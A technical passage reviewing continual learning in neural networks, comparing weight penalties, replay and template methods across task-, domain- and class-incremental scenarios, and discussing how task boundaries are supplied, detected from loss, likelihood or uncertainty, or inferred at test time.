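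A network with a single output layer can favor the latest task or fail to learn it. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), weight penalties moved nearly all the output probability to the latest task. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) ran EWC with a strong penalty and a single output layer on Split MNIST. Accuracy on old digits fell by only 8 points on average after the network had learned them, but on the last pair the network was 77 points behind one trained on all the data. They call this inability to learn new tasks intransigence, and attribute it to training data that contain only the current task's labels while the test covers every class so far.

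### Replay and templates

Replay lets the network compare classes from different tasks, which a weight penalty does not. When a stored image of a 0 appears in a batch of 2s and 3s and all the units are active, the gradient step raises unit 0 and lowers units 2 and 3 on that image, which directly corrects the inequality above. Van de Ven and colleagues replayed as many images as there were new ones in each batch, and gave the replayed part of the loss more weight as the number of tasks grew. Replay has this effect only if the units of both tasks are active. In their task-incremental runs, a replayed 0 activates only the head for 0 and 1, which preserves that head's ability to tell the two digits apart but doesn't put its scores on the same scale as those of the other heads.

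The old images may be useful even without their class names. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) trained a network with a single head for all ten digits and penalised changes in its outputs on a small set of inputs (probes) from earlier tasks. These outputs include the scores for digits the network hadn't learned yet, so the penalty discourages a new digit's unit from responding to an old image. The method scored 77.9% on Split MNIST, against 19.8% for EWC and 19.7% for no protection. Learning without forgetting, the distillation method, scored 80.3% in the same experiment but only 21.89% in van de Ven and colleagues' comparison, probably because Hidekel and Raviv also applied it to stored probes, whereas van de Ven and colleagues used only images from the current task.

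Templates avoid the need to compare classes during training. The system learns a separate description of each class and, at test time, picks the class whose description fits the image best. iCaRL averages the features of a class's stored images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The generative classifier trains a small generative model on each class alone, estimates how probable the image is under each model, and picks the class with the highest probability. Unlike the scores of separately trained heads, these probabilities share a scale, because each model has to spread a total probability of one over all possible images and can't raise its score for one image without lowering it for others.

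Van de Ven and colleagues hypothesize that replay or templates may be necessary to distinguish classes that never appear together. Replay lets the network compare these classes during training, and templates let it compare them when it classifies. Hidekel and Raviv's result fits this hypothesis only if stored probes count as a form of replay.

### The same methods in three scenarios

Their benchmark on CIFAR-100 is harder than Split MNIST. CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 500 training images and 100 test images of each. They divided the classes at random into ten tasks of ten. The network had five convolutional layers followed by two trainable layers of 2,000 units. They trained the convolutional layers beforehand on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes, and then froze them. They trained on 5,000 batches of 256 images for each task, and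 every figure is an average over ten runs. All methods received task labels during training.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one task after another | 61.43% | 18.42% | 7.71% |
| EWC | 76.34% | 21.65% | 8.24% |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.59% | 29.45% | 25.57% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.43% | 39.00% | 37.57% |
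| Generative classifier | not run | not run | 46.83% |
| Separate small networks | 76.83% | cannot run | cannot run |
| All 100 classes together | 78.78% | 46.85% | 49.78% |

EWC and replay score almost the same when the label is available. Without it, the network must choose among all 100 classes, and replay scores more than four times as high as EWC. EWC's 8.24% is about a tenth of its score with the label, which is consistent with a network that recognises the last ten classes and almost nothing else. The generative classifier comes within three points of joint training without storing any images, though its models have extra parameters.

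In the domain-incremental column, each of the ten output units stands for ten unrelated classes, so an apple and a bus might share one. Joint training does slightly worse there than with a unit for each class, even though the network has a tenth as many answers to choose from. A developer with a list of distinct classes gains nothing by making them share units.

### Class-incremental results in 2026

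These figures date from 2022, and all of them are low because the network is modest. *DRDN* (2026) trains a transformer with about 11 million parameters from scratch on the same dataset. Trained on all 100 classes together, it reaches 81.49%, compared with 49.78% for van de Ven and colleagues' network. A class-incremental score on CIFAR-100 therefore means little without the same network's joint-training score.

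Many researchers now start from a pre-trained network that already has good general features. *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same split of CIFAR-100, ten tasks of ten classes, but its transformer has already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Many of those classes resemble the ones in CIFAR-100, so features that separate a future class from a past one may exist before the first task begins. Pre-trained features also change less during continual learning. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) corrects for shifts in the features when no old images are available. Its gains were largest on older tasks when the network trained from scratch. They were limited with a pre-trained network, because practitioners usually train such a network so gently that its features hardly change. Pre-training eases the half of Lesort and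 colleagues' problem that concerns features, but the output layer still has to put old and new classes on one scale.

Systems that work without a task label at test time can now handle large numbers of classes. *Compensating Visual Insufficiency with Stratified Language Guidance for Long-Tail Class Incremental Learning* (2026) reports 76.1% on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes in styles such as paintings and cartoons, after ten tasks, and 73.7% after twenty. Some classes in that experiment had far fewer training images than others. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, learned in ten steps of 100, *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) raises the final accuracy of an earlier method from 62.31% to 63.21%. Its average over all the steps is higher, at 70.42%, because the early steps involve fewer classes, so the final accuracy is the figure to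 compare with the table above.

Weight penalties alone still perform poorly with a single output layer. On Split CIFAR-10, Hidekel and Raviv measured 18.7% accuracy for EWC, 17.5% for no protection, and only 32.0% for their own probe penalty. To explain EWC's weakness, they separate changes in a network's outputs on old images into those along a few directions that new training easily disturbs and those along all other directions. On Split MNIST, EWC reduced the change along the easily disturbed directions from 305.1 to 262.5, while the probe penalty, which targets those directions, reduced it to 2.0.

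### The argument over multi-head tests

In 2018, two groups at Oxford objected that the way researchers tested their methods made the methods look better than they were. Chaudhry and colleagues compared methods with and without the task label at test time. On Split MNIST, synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty related to EWC, scored 99.3% with the label and 57.6% without it. EWC and their own method, RWalk, also scored 99.3% with the label. They remarked that such results give the impression that the problem is solved, and pointed out that in the extreme case of one class per task, the task label would be the answer.

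They also found that replaying only ten stored images of each digit raised synaptic intelligence's accuracy without the task label from 57.6% to 78.7%. Almost all of the gain came from learning new digits better, while forgetting of old ones got somewhat worse.

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, separated the effect of the label in training from its effect at test. They trained a single-head network with all its units active and used the label only at test, to rule out digits from other tasks. This made every method look good, including those that forgot all but the last pair of digits without the label. In their example, a network that has learned four pairs may call a 1 a 7, which it saw more recently, but it will probably be right if the test allows only 0 and 1 as answers. They conclude that most weight-penalty methods can still tell old classes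 apart if something else identifies the task.

They also argue, more practically, that if the task is always known, a developer could train a separate classifier for each task and switch between them, usually with better results. They accept multi-head tests in some cases, since some applications do supply the label, but they want researchers to state prominently when a paper uses separate heads.

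Van de Ven and colleagues reply that problems with known tasks are real, but that researchers had been comparing their methods with plain sequential training, which is easy to beat. They argue that the right baseline is the one Farquhar and Gal's argument suggests, a separate small network for each task. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, they divided the available parameters among ten networks, each with two layers of 400 units on top of the shared frozen layers. These networks scored 76.83%, beating EWC, replay and four of the other six methods. Only learning without forgetting and a method that replays generated features did better. EWC scored 76.34%, well above the 61.43% of plain sequential training, but a developer who already had the task labels would have had no reason to use it instead of separate networks.

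Separate networks for each task don't forget, so preventing forgetting is not an achievement in task-incremental learning. To outperform them, a method has to make learning one task help with another, which van de Ven and colleagues regard as the real challenge. Saving parameters or computing time would also be worthwhile.

The choice of head can also change conclusions about sequence length and architecture. Cossu, Carta and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that read their input one piece at a time. With a single head, longer input sequences caused more forgetting. With a head per task, this effect disappeared, and networks given plain training kept most of what they had learned. On spoken words, replay with a single head scored 81% in a feedforward network and 73% in a recurrent one, but with separate heads the recurrent network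 scored higher. Cossu and colleagues would reserve multi-head tests for applications that need high accuracy on easily distinguished tasks, and never use them to draw general conclusions about continual learning.

Multi-head results are evidence of how well a network retains each task separately, and some problems, such as MultiMNIST, can't be solved without a task label. But they don't show whether the network can tell the tasks apart. A developer whose users won't supply labels should ignore multi-head results unless the system can infer which head to use. *DRDN* keeps multi-head and single-head results separate by leaving task-incremental methods out of its comparisons.

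### Using the label inside the network

Besides selecting an output layer, a task label can determine which hidden units are active. Context-dependent gating picks a random subset of the hidden units for each task and sets them to zero whenever that task comes up, in both training and testing. Different tasks then rely on partly different units, so training on one does less damage to performance on another.

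On Permuted MNIST with ten scrambling patterns, van de Ven and Tolias first used the task label in the usual way, with one output layer per task. EWC scored 94.74%, barely better than the 94.31% it reached with a single output layer and no label. They suspected that the label would help more in the early layers, because the tasks differ in how the pixels are arranged. So they repeated the experiment, using the label to gate hidden units instead of to select an output layer.

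| Method | Label picks the output layer | Label gates the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.79% | 90.41% |
| EWC | 94.74% | 96.94% |
| Learning without forgetting | 69.84% | 84.21% |
| Replay of generated images | 92.52% | 95.31% |

Every method improved, including three tested methods that the table omits. But gating isn't always the better choice. On Split CIFAR-100 it scored 69.86%, seven points below separate small networks. The tasks there differ in their classes, and the frozen early layers serve all of them equally well, so a gate has less to separate.

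A method described as "single-head" may still need task labels. A gated network, for example, needs the label for every test image even if it has only one output layer. Van de Ven and Tolias therefore prefer to classify experiments by what the network receives at test time rather than by the shape of its last layer.

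## Supplying or detecting task changes during training

Most of the methods compared so far received task labels during training, even in experiments that withheld them at test time. In practice, the data may change at unknown times or a little every day. A developer then has to infer the task from other signals, such as the class labels or a jump in the loss, or choose a method that doesn't need task boundaries.

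### What methods do with a training-time label

EWC uses the label when a task ends. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay* (Pfülb and Gepperth, 2021) describes a version that adds a new penalty on weight changes at each task boundary and keeps the earlier ones. Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates each weight's importance throughout training, from how much the weight's movement has lowered the loss, but it also adds its penalty at the end of a task (Lässig, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2023, *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*).

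Other methods save a copy of a model. Learning without forgetting copies the classifier, while *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (Henning, Cervera and colleagues, 2021) copies a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork receives a short vector that stands for the task and returns the weights for that task. The method saves a copy of the hypernetwork before each new task, and during training it penalises any change in the weights generated for old tasks. On Split MNIST, with the task label available at test, the simplest version scored 99.65% both right after learning each task and at the end. A boundary signal is not enough for this method, because it has to know which task's vector to use.

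Methods that reserve part of the network for each task use the task label to open a new output layer or mask. Replay methods may use it to decide how much old data to mix in. In Pfülb and Gepperth's method, the start of a task triggers the generation of images from past tasks, and if the number of classes doubles, so does the number of training iterations. Some replay methods need only class labels. In *Energy-Based Models for Continual Learning*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) divide a fixed memory equally among all the classes seen so far.

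An error in the signal affects these methods differently.

| What the method does at a boundary | Signal missing | Signal late | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes weight importance | Nothing protects the finished task | The penalty protects weights that the new task has already changed | The penalty stiffens while the task is half learned |
| Saves a copy of the model | The copy lacks the latest task | The copy has already forgotten part of it | The copy inherits the model's recent errors |
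| Opens a new head or mask | Two tasks share one, and the second overwrites the first | The first batches of the new task damage the old head | One task is split between two heads |
| Divides the replay store by task | Two tasks share one quota | A few examples count towards the wrong task | One task gets two quotas |

Pfülb and Gepperth describe forgetting as abrupt and nearly complete after a few training iterations on the next task, so a task-change signal delayed by even a hundred batches may come too late to preserve much of what the model had learned.

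Rao, Visin and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning*, tested how the timing of saved model copies affects replay. Their model, CURL, learned the ten MNIST digits one after another, for 10,000 steps each, without class labels. It sorted the images into clusters and alternated between batches of real images and batches generated by a saved copy of itself. They scored it by assigning each cluster to its most common digit. CURL scored 77.74% when it saved the copy exactly as the digit changed, 49.14% when it saved ten times as often, and 45.35% with no replay. Rao and colleagues explain that if the copies are too frequent, the generated images drift along with the model. Timing mattered much less on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, where all three versions scored between 12% and 14%.

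### The labels trick

When tasks have different classes, the class labels identify the task. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2018) uses this in its "labels trick", which computes the softmax only over the classes that occur in each training batch. If a batch contains only 3s and 4s, the loss compares only output units 3 and 4. At test time the network still predicts from among all the classes.

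Zeno and colleagues tried the trick on Split MNIST with a separate output unit for each digit. Memory aware synapses (MAS) penalizes changes to each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the network's output.

| Method | Loss over all ten digits | With the labels trick |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training (SGD) | 19.46% | 52.71% |
| Plain training (Adam) | 19.71% | 37.52% |
| EWC | 19.80% | 37.98% |
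| SI | 19.67% | 58.44% |
| MAS | 19.52% | 60.43% |

The choice between SGD and Adam, two standard rules for updating weights, mattered more here than whether the network used EWC. The gains come from no longer lowering the scores of digits absent from each batch. The results stay far below the 97.53% of joint training because the trick doesn't put different tasks' scores on a common scale. Zeno and colleagues attribute the remaining error to predicting the wrong task at test time.

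Li and colleagues applied the same restriction to CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. Accuracy hardly improved with plain training, from 19.06% to 19.22%, but rose from 18.99% to 36.51% with EWC. This is probably because the restriction protects only the output units. On photographs the earlier layers change more from task to task, so they need protection too.

The trick can't be used to learn digits one at a time. If a batch contains a single class, the softmax runs over one unit, which gets a probability of 1 whatever its score, so the loss is $-\log 1 = 0$ and the network learns nothing. The trick also has no effect when all tasks share the same classes, as in the even-or-odd version of Split MNIST.

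### Detecting a change from the loss

When the class labels don't reveal the task, a rise in the training loss may. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, built a detector on this idea to make MAS work on a continuous stream. It follows the average loss over a sliding window of recent batches. When the loss settles on a plateau, the system assumes that it has learned the current material and computes the importance of each weight. It then waits for a peak before it looks for another plateau. Aljundi's thesis, *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), gives the rule for a peak as

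$$\mu(L_{\text{win}}) > \mu_L^{\text{old}} + \sigma_L^{\text{old}}$$

where the left side is the average loss in the current window, and the right side is the mean plus one standard deviation of the losses on the last plateau.

With this order of events, the system saves the importances while the old task is still intact, so noticing the change late does little harm. Missing a peak is worse, because the system then never computes importances for the second task and cannot protect it when the third arrives. A false peak adds an extra importance estimate for the same task. Summing these estimates would produce very large penalties and exploding gradients, so Aljundi and colleagues keep a running average instead.

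The system also has no complete dataset on which to compute importance, because earlier data from the stream is no longer available. Instead, it uses a small buffer of hard examples, which it updates at every step by keeping those with the highest loss. Aljundi and colleagues tested the system on a face recogniser trained on soap series and on a robot that learned to avoid collisions. Both tests are closer to real streams than Split MNIST is.

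*TAME Task Agnostic Continual Learning using Multiple Experts* (Zhu, 2024) also uses the loss to detect task switches, in a system with several expert networks. When the task switches, the loss of the expert in use deviates from its usual value. Several experts could also help with recurring tasks, since an expert that learned a task earlier should have a low loss on it.

### Choosing a threshold

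Any detector of this kind needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more task changes but raises more false alarms. Suppose a network's loss has levelled off on one task and varies from batch to batch with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The next task is fairly similar, so the loss on its first batches averages 0.40 with the same standard deviation. Aljundi's rule sets the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation, which is 0.30. If the losses are independent and normally distributed, and the detector checks separate groups of batches, its error rates are as follows.

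| Threshold | Batches averaged per check | False alarms in 900 old-task batches | Chance of missing the change at the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 143 | 16% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

Any threshold on the loss of a single batch will often miss task changes or signal false ones. Averaging nine losses cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a threshold midway between the mean losses before and after a change is three standard deviations from each instead of one.

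The network also keeps learning while the detector averages the loss. If the loss on the new task falls steadily from 0.40 to 0.20 over the nine batches being averaged, the average is 0.30, which equals the threshold, and the detector misses the change half the time. The best number of batches to average depends on how fast the network adapts, which a developer can measure on past data.

### Detecting a change from the inputs

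A detector can also ask whether the inputs look unfamiliar. Pfülb and Gepperth's model, Gaussian mixture replay, describes the training images as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Cluster $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and share $\pi_k$ of the images. The model uses the same clusters to classify images and to generate images like the old ones for replay. It also computes a log-likelihood, $\log p(x)$, for each new batch, which falls when the images are unlike those it was trained on. Pfülb and Gepperth declare a task boundary when the log-likelihood stays below 80% of its running value for more than ten checks, and then declare no new boundary for 500 training iterations.

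They tested the rule ten times on ten tasks of one class each, with 200 passes through the data per task. The detector found the boundaries after about ten iterations, which is as fast as the rule allows. For their main experiments, however, they switched the detector off and supplied the boundaries to both their own model and EWC, so the results don't include any accuracy lost to detection errors. On MNIST, with one digit per task in numerical order, their model finished 23.3 points below its joint-training accuracy of 87.4%, and EWC finished 74.5 points below its own 97.57%.

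The 80% rule also depends on the log-likelihood being positive, which is possible because $p(x)$ is a density and can exceed 1. If the running value were −200, the threshold would be −160, and an ordinary batch at −200 would already be below it. The pixel scale matters too, since changing it from 0–1 to 0–255 lowers the log-likelihood of a 784-pixel image by $784 \times \ln 255$, or about 4,344, without changing the picture. A developer who adapts this rule would do better to set the threshold as a fixed drop, measured in standard deviations of the log-likelihood on familiar data.

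Henning and colleagues compared two signals for detecting task changes, the loss and the uncertainty of the network's predictions. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the network puts nearly all the probability on one class and high when it spreads it across many classes. The network learned ten Permuted MNIST tasks, with 5,000 iterations on each. They averaged each signal over ten iterations and ignored it for 1,000 iterations after an alarm, because both signals stay high while the network learns a new task.

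A threshold detects every task boundary without a false alarm if it is below the signal's lowest value at any real boundary and above its highest value anywhere else. Such thresholds covered 65.80% of the signal's range for uncertainty and 14.11% for the loss. Either signal could therefore have detected every change, but a much wider range of thresholds worked for uncertainty. Henning and colleagues calculated these ranges after seeing all the boundaries, whereas a learner on a live stream has to set its threshold in advance.

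Uncertainty also has the advantage of needing no class labels. But Henning and colleagues warn that it works only if the inputs of successive tasks differ enough, and Permuted MNIST is an easy case. The method would fail on MultiMNIST, because the pictures stay the same when the task changes. The network stays confident and the likelihood doesn't fall, so only the loss rises.

### Abrupt changes, gradual drift and returning tasks

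All three signals work best when the task changes abruptly, and experiments on detectors mostly test abrupt changes. Zeno and colleagues describe two kinds of gradual change. Examples of the new task may become steadily more common among examples of the old one, or the data themselves may change, as if pictures of cheetahs slowly turned into pictures of cats.

A threshold relative to a running average can miss a gradual change. Suppose a model's log-likelihood falls from 1,000 to 200. If it falls at once, the new value is 20% of the running value and the 80% rule fires. If it falls steadily over 10,000 steps and the running value is the average of the last 100, the current value is never more than about 4 below the average, a gap of at most 2%. The rule never fires, although the data have changed just as much. A threshold fixed at an earlier plateau, like Aljundi's, doesn't drift with the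 data, but the network may adapt fast enough to keep its loss low throughout, leaving no peak to detect.

When an old task returns, the loss and the uncertainty rise only if the network has forgotten it, and the detector then treats it as new. If the network still remembers the task, its return goes undetected, which can harm the task that has just ended. Suppose that a Gaussian mixture model learns the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and that 0 and 1 then return. If the change isn't detected, the model doesn't generate a new set of old images. Its existing set predates 4 and 5, so the model can forget those digits while it trains on 0 and 1.

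| Signal | Abrupt change, new inputs | Abrupt change, same inputs but new answers | Gradual drift | Old task returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Detects it if the loss rises | Detects it | Misses it if the network keeps up | Alarm only if forgotten |
| Likelihood of the inputs | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it if the running value keeps up | Alarm only if forgotten |
| Uncertainty of the predictions | Detects it if the inputs are different enough | Misses it | Misses it if the network keeps up | Alarm only if forgotten |

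The learner cannot tell from any of these signals which task has returned, so it has to compare the new data with each task it knows.

### Weight protection at every step

Bayesian gradient descent, or BGD, from Zeno and colleagues, has no special step at a boundary. It stores two numbers for each weight $i$, a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that expresses how uncertain the weight is. At each step it samples several versions of the network, $\theta_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i \sigma_i$, with $\varepsilon_i$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and averages their gradients. With $g_i$ for the average of $\partial L / \partial \theta_i$ and $c_i$ for the average of $\varepsilon_i \, \partial L / \partial \theta_i$, the updates are

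$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \eta \, \sigma_i^2 \, g_i$$

$$\sigma_i \leftarrow \sigma_i \sqrt{1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i c_i\right)^2} - \tfrac{1}{2} \sigma_i^2 c_i$$

The first line is ordinary gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each weight, proportional to $\sigma_i^2$. In the second line, $c_i$ is approximately the curvature of the loss times $\sigma_i$. Where the loss curves steeply upwards, a small change in the weight increases the loss a lot, so $\sigma_i$ shrinks and the weight moves more slowly from then on.

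For example, take a weight with $\sigma_i = 0.06$, the starting value in one of Zeno and colleagues' experiments, and a curvature of 100. Then $c_i = 6$, and one step reduces $\sigma_i$ to about 0.050, which cuts the weight's learning rate by 30%. A weight with no curvature keeps its full learning rate and can still change during later tasks. On Permuted MNIST, they found that most weights still had a standard deviation close to 0.06 after the first task, and that the share with much smaller values grew with each task.

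BGD slows changes to a weight but, unlike EWC, doesn't pull it back toward its old value, so a long enough run of new data can still move it far.

On Permuted MNIST, with ten output units shared by all tasks, BGD performed about as well as SI and variational continual learning (VCL), a related Bayesian method, even though only SI and VCL received boundary signals. All three trained for 300 passes through the data per task. With 20 passes, SI did slightly better than the other two. BGD also kept its average accuracy high when the tasks blended into one another. EWC and MAS have no natural way to run on such a stream, so Zeno and colleagues tested MAS and Online EWC, a less demanding version of EWC, by carrying out the boundary step at every iteration, which they say takes too much computation for most methods.

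Like the weight penalties, BGD doesn't solve class-incremental learning. On Split MNIST it scored 19.64%, the same as training without any method to prevent forgetting, and 46.34% with the labels trick.

Lässig and colleagues activate only a small share of the units in each layer for any image and change only those units' incoming weights. Extra connections within each layer learn which units should be active together. The method performed about as well as EWC and SI on Split MNIST without any information about task boundaries. This result is useful for the even-or-odd version, but EWC and SI barely improve on plain training in the ten-digit version, so matching them there means little.

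### Gradual change can make learning easier

Li and colleagues tested an energy-based model, which takes an image and a class and returns a number, the energy, that should be low when the two match. Training lowers the energy of the correct class and raises that of one wrong class, chosen at random from the current batch. Like the labels trick, this method does not train on classes absent from the batch and needs no task labels.

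Each method ran in two settings, without stored images. In the first, the tasks changed abruptly and the method received the task boundaries. In the second, each class became steadily more common and then less common, with no boundary signal, so Online EWC and SI carried out their boundary step after every batch. In both settings, the network had to choose among all the classes.

| Method | Split MNIST, marked boundaries | Split MNIST, gradual | CIFAR-100, marked boundaries | CIFAR-100, gradual |
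|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 19.90% | 24.03% | 8.18% | 9.85% |
| Online EWC | 19.96% | 39.62% | 8.38% | 9.57% |
| SI | 19.99% | 28.79% | 9.24% | 10.42% |
| BGD | 19.64% | 21.65% | not run | 8.50% |
| Energy-based model | 53.12% | 81.78% | 30.28% | 34.39% |

Every method tested in both settings did better without marked boundaries, probably because a gradual stream mixes classes from neighbouring tasks in the same batch, so the network can compare them directly. The energy-based model gains the most because its training consists of these comparisons. The mixing therefore helps more than losing the boundary signal hurts, at least for methods that make little use of that signal in class-incremental learning.

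CURL gives the same result without class labels. With the copy saved at fixed intervals, it scored 77.74% on abrupt changes and 79.38% on gradual ones. When the model chose when to save the copy, the scores were 57.76% and 64.93%. In both cases the model used many more clusters on gradual changes, which may account for some of the gain.

### Replay stores and growing models

Replay can work without boundaries if it chooses its stored examples at random. Reservoir sampling does this with a store of $M$ examples. It keeps the first $M$, and then admits example number $n$ with probability $M/n$, in place of a randomly chosen one. Each later arrival $j$ removes a given stored example with probability $1/j$, so the chance that example $i$ is still there after $n$ arrivals is

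$$\frac{M}{i} \cdot \frac{i}{i+1} \cdot \frac{i+1}{i+2} \cdots \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{M}{n}$$

which is the same for every example. (The first $M$ examples enter with certainty and end up with the same chance.) Buzzega and colleagues used such a store, with 200 places, for their plain replay on Split MNIST.

A store filled at random has about the same proportions as the stream, so a task that contributes 1,000 of 60,000 images gets about 3 of the store's 200 places. Task labels would let the system give each task an equal share, but class labels can often do the same job. *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries* (Bang, Koh and colleagues, 2022) describes *GDumb* as greedily balancing the number of stored examples per class. This fixes the imbalance between classes, but it can't protect a rare style of a common class, such as a few hundred 3s in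 unusual handwriting.

A replay method also needs a rule for using its stored examples. *Online continual learning with no task boundaries* (Aljundi et al., 2019) starts from the same principle as GEM, that no learning step should increase the loss on old examples, but assumes the stream contains no task information.

CURL models images with a mixture of clusters and adds a cluster when the existing ones fit enough images poorly. A neural network infers which cluster an image belongs to. Images with a log-likelihood below a threshold go into a buffer. When the buffer is full, CURL creates a new cluster, initializes it with the parameters of the cluster that best fits the buffered images, and trains briefly on the buffer. Each new cluster adds about 10,000 parameters, compared with about 2.5 million in the shared network.

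The threshold again controls a trade-off. As Rao and colleagues raised it, the model stored more images as badly explained and the number of clusters on MNIST rose from 12 to 71, while accuracy reached at most 84%. A model with a fixed 25 clusters scored 51%, compared with about 77% for one that grew to 25.

CURL can also use its own growth as a boundary signal, by saving the copy for replay just before it opens a cluster. This used no information about the digits and scored 57.76%, compared with 45.35% without replay. When the copies coincided with the true changes, CURL reached 77.74%, 20 points higher. So even a model that detects new data on its own can lose a lot through badly timed copies.

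A version of CURL trained with class labels scored 92.59% on Split MNIST when choosing among all ten digits. Rao and colleagues compared this with published results of 91.24% for a method that replays generated images and 94.57% for iCaRL, which stores real images.

### Blurry boundaries and wrong class labels

In real streams, tasks often differ in their overall mix of classes without being cleanly separated. Bang and colleagues call tasks blurry when they share classes in different proportions, with each class being a major class in one task and a minor class in all the others. In their blurry-10 stream, 10% of the images in each task belong to minor classes.

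That small share breaks some ways of finding the boundary. A random batch of 64 images has a $0.9^{64}$ chance, or about 0.1%, of containing no minor class, so a system that infers the task from the set of classes in the batch will almost always receive classes from several tasks. Every class may appear in the first task, so a new class no longer marks a change. Class proportions still mark a change, but a system has to average over enough images to estimate them. The extra classes may help the labels trick, because they let the network compare classes from different tasks.

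Bang and colleagues combined blurry tasks with wrong labels, which are common when many people label data in a hurry. Wrong labels are a problem for any store that favours hard or varied examples. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" usually has a high loss, so a rule that keeps the highest-loss examples tends to keep mislabelled ones. Aljundi and colleagues' buffer follows such a rule, and Aljundi's thesis states that the method assumes each training label is valid.

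Bang and colleagues instead score every stored example by its loss and its similarity to other examples with the same label, and drop the one with the highest score. A high loss suggests a wrong label, and a high similarity means the example adds little. They also correct some suspect labels and train on others as if they had no label. Their method outperformed combinations of earlier ones on four datasets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blurry boundaries, because it also changes the labels.

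### Task boundaries in place of class labels

Some recent methods need the task boundary more than older ones did. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies class-incremental learning in which each task brings only the names of its new classes and a set of unlabelled images. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, estimates how well each image fits each name, and a classifier trains on the estimates. The classifier doesn't receive the task at test time, when it must choose among all the classes seen so far. In each of the 18 settings tested, the method had the best average accuracy among those trained without labels.

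During training, however, the method depends heavily on the task boundary, because CLIP compares each image only with the class names in the current task. In the version with ten equal tasks, this excludes at least nine tenths of the final list of classes before CLIP processes the image. The method also keeps no old images and never revises its estimates after a task ends, so the boundary determines when they become final.

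If a wrong task boundary put an image of an old class in a later task, CLIP would have to give it the name of a new class, and the classifier would retain that error. On a blurry stream, the method would also need to consider the names of old classes, which would make CLIP's estimates less accurate for every image.

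## Inferring the task from the input at test time

A system that gets no task label at test time can try to infer the task from the input and then use the components stored for that task, such as an output layer, a mask or a small set of extra weights. A reinforcement learning agent can also use its rewards as evidence about the task, but a classifier has only the input. The classifier's accuracy depends on how often it identifies the right task and how accurate it is within that task.

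### Two probabilities multiplied together

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, treat these as two problems. Task prediction means inferring from the input which task it belongs to. Within-task prediction means choosing the right class when the task is already fixed. In general, the probability of a class is a sum over every task that the input $x$ might come from. In class-incremental learning only one term of the sum is left, because a class of task $k$ doesn't occur in any other task:

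$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{task } k \mid x) \cdot P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{task } k)$$

For example, a system might assign a picture of a 3 from Split MNIST a probability of 0.80 of belonging to the task with digits 2 and 3, and a probability of 0.95 of being a 3 if it belongs to that task. The overall probability of a 3 is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

The formula assumes that no input could belong to two tasks, or to two classes of the same task. Split MNIST meets both conditions, but MultiMNIST doesn't, because the same image appears in both tasks. Blurry task boundaries, where a class reappears in later data, are easier to handle. If the first batch contains dogs, cats and tigers and the second contains dogs, computers and cars, Kim and colleagues count only computers and cars as the second task and treat the new dogs as extra training data for the first.

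The formula also covers a network with a single output layer. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.57 to 3, 0.03 to 2 and 0.40 to 8. The pair 2 and 3 has a total probability of 0.60, and the probability of 3 within that pair is 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. The network is good at telling a 3 from a 2 but poor at telling the two pairs apart.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, so the product becomes a sum:

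$$L_{\text{class}} = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{within}}$$

The probability a model gives the right class is the probability it gives the right task times the probability it gives the right class within that task, so the log losses of the two parts add. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95, for example, have losses of 0.22 and 0.05, which add up to 0.27. If the task loss is at most $\delta$ and the within-task loss is at most $\epsilon$, the loss over all classes is at most $\delta + \epsilon$, so being good at both parts is sufficient. It is also necessary, because neither probability can be smaller than their product. A model that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 must give the right task at least 0.9. These theorems apply to a finished model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show how to train one.

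### The cost of choosing the wrong task

When a system answers only from the classes of the task it predicts, a wrong task always means a wrong answer. If such a system has 95% within-task accuracy and 80% task-prediction accuracy, and the two kinds of error are independent, it gets about 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of its answers right. The result would be 80% if the errors overlapped as much as possible and 75% if they never overlapped. Perfect within-task prediction would raise the 76% only to 80%, whereas perfect task prediction would raise it to 95%.

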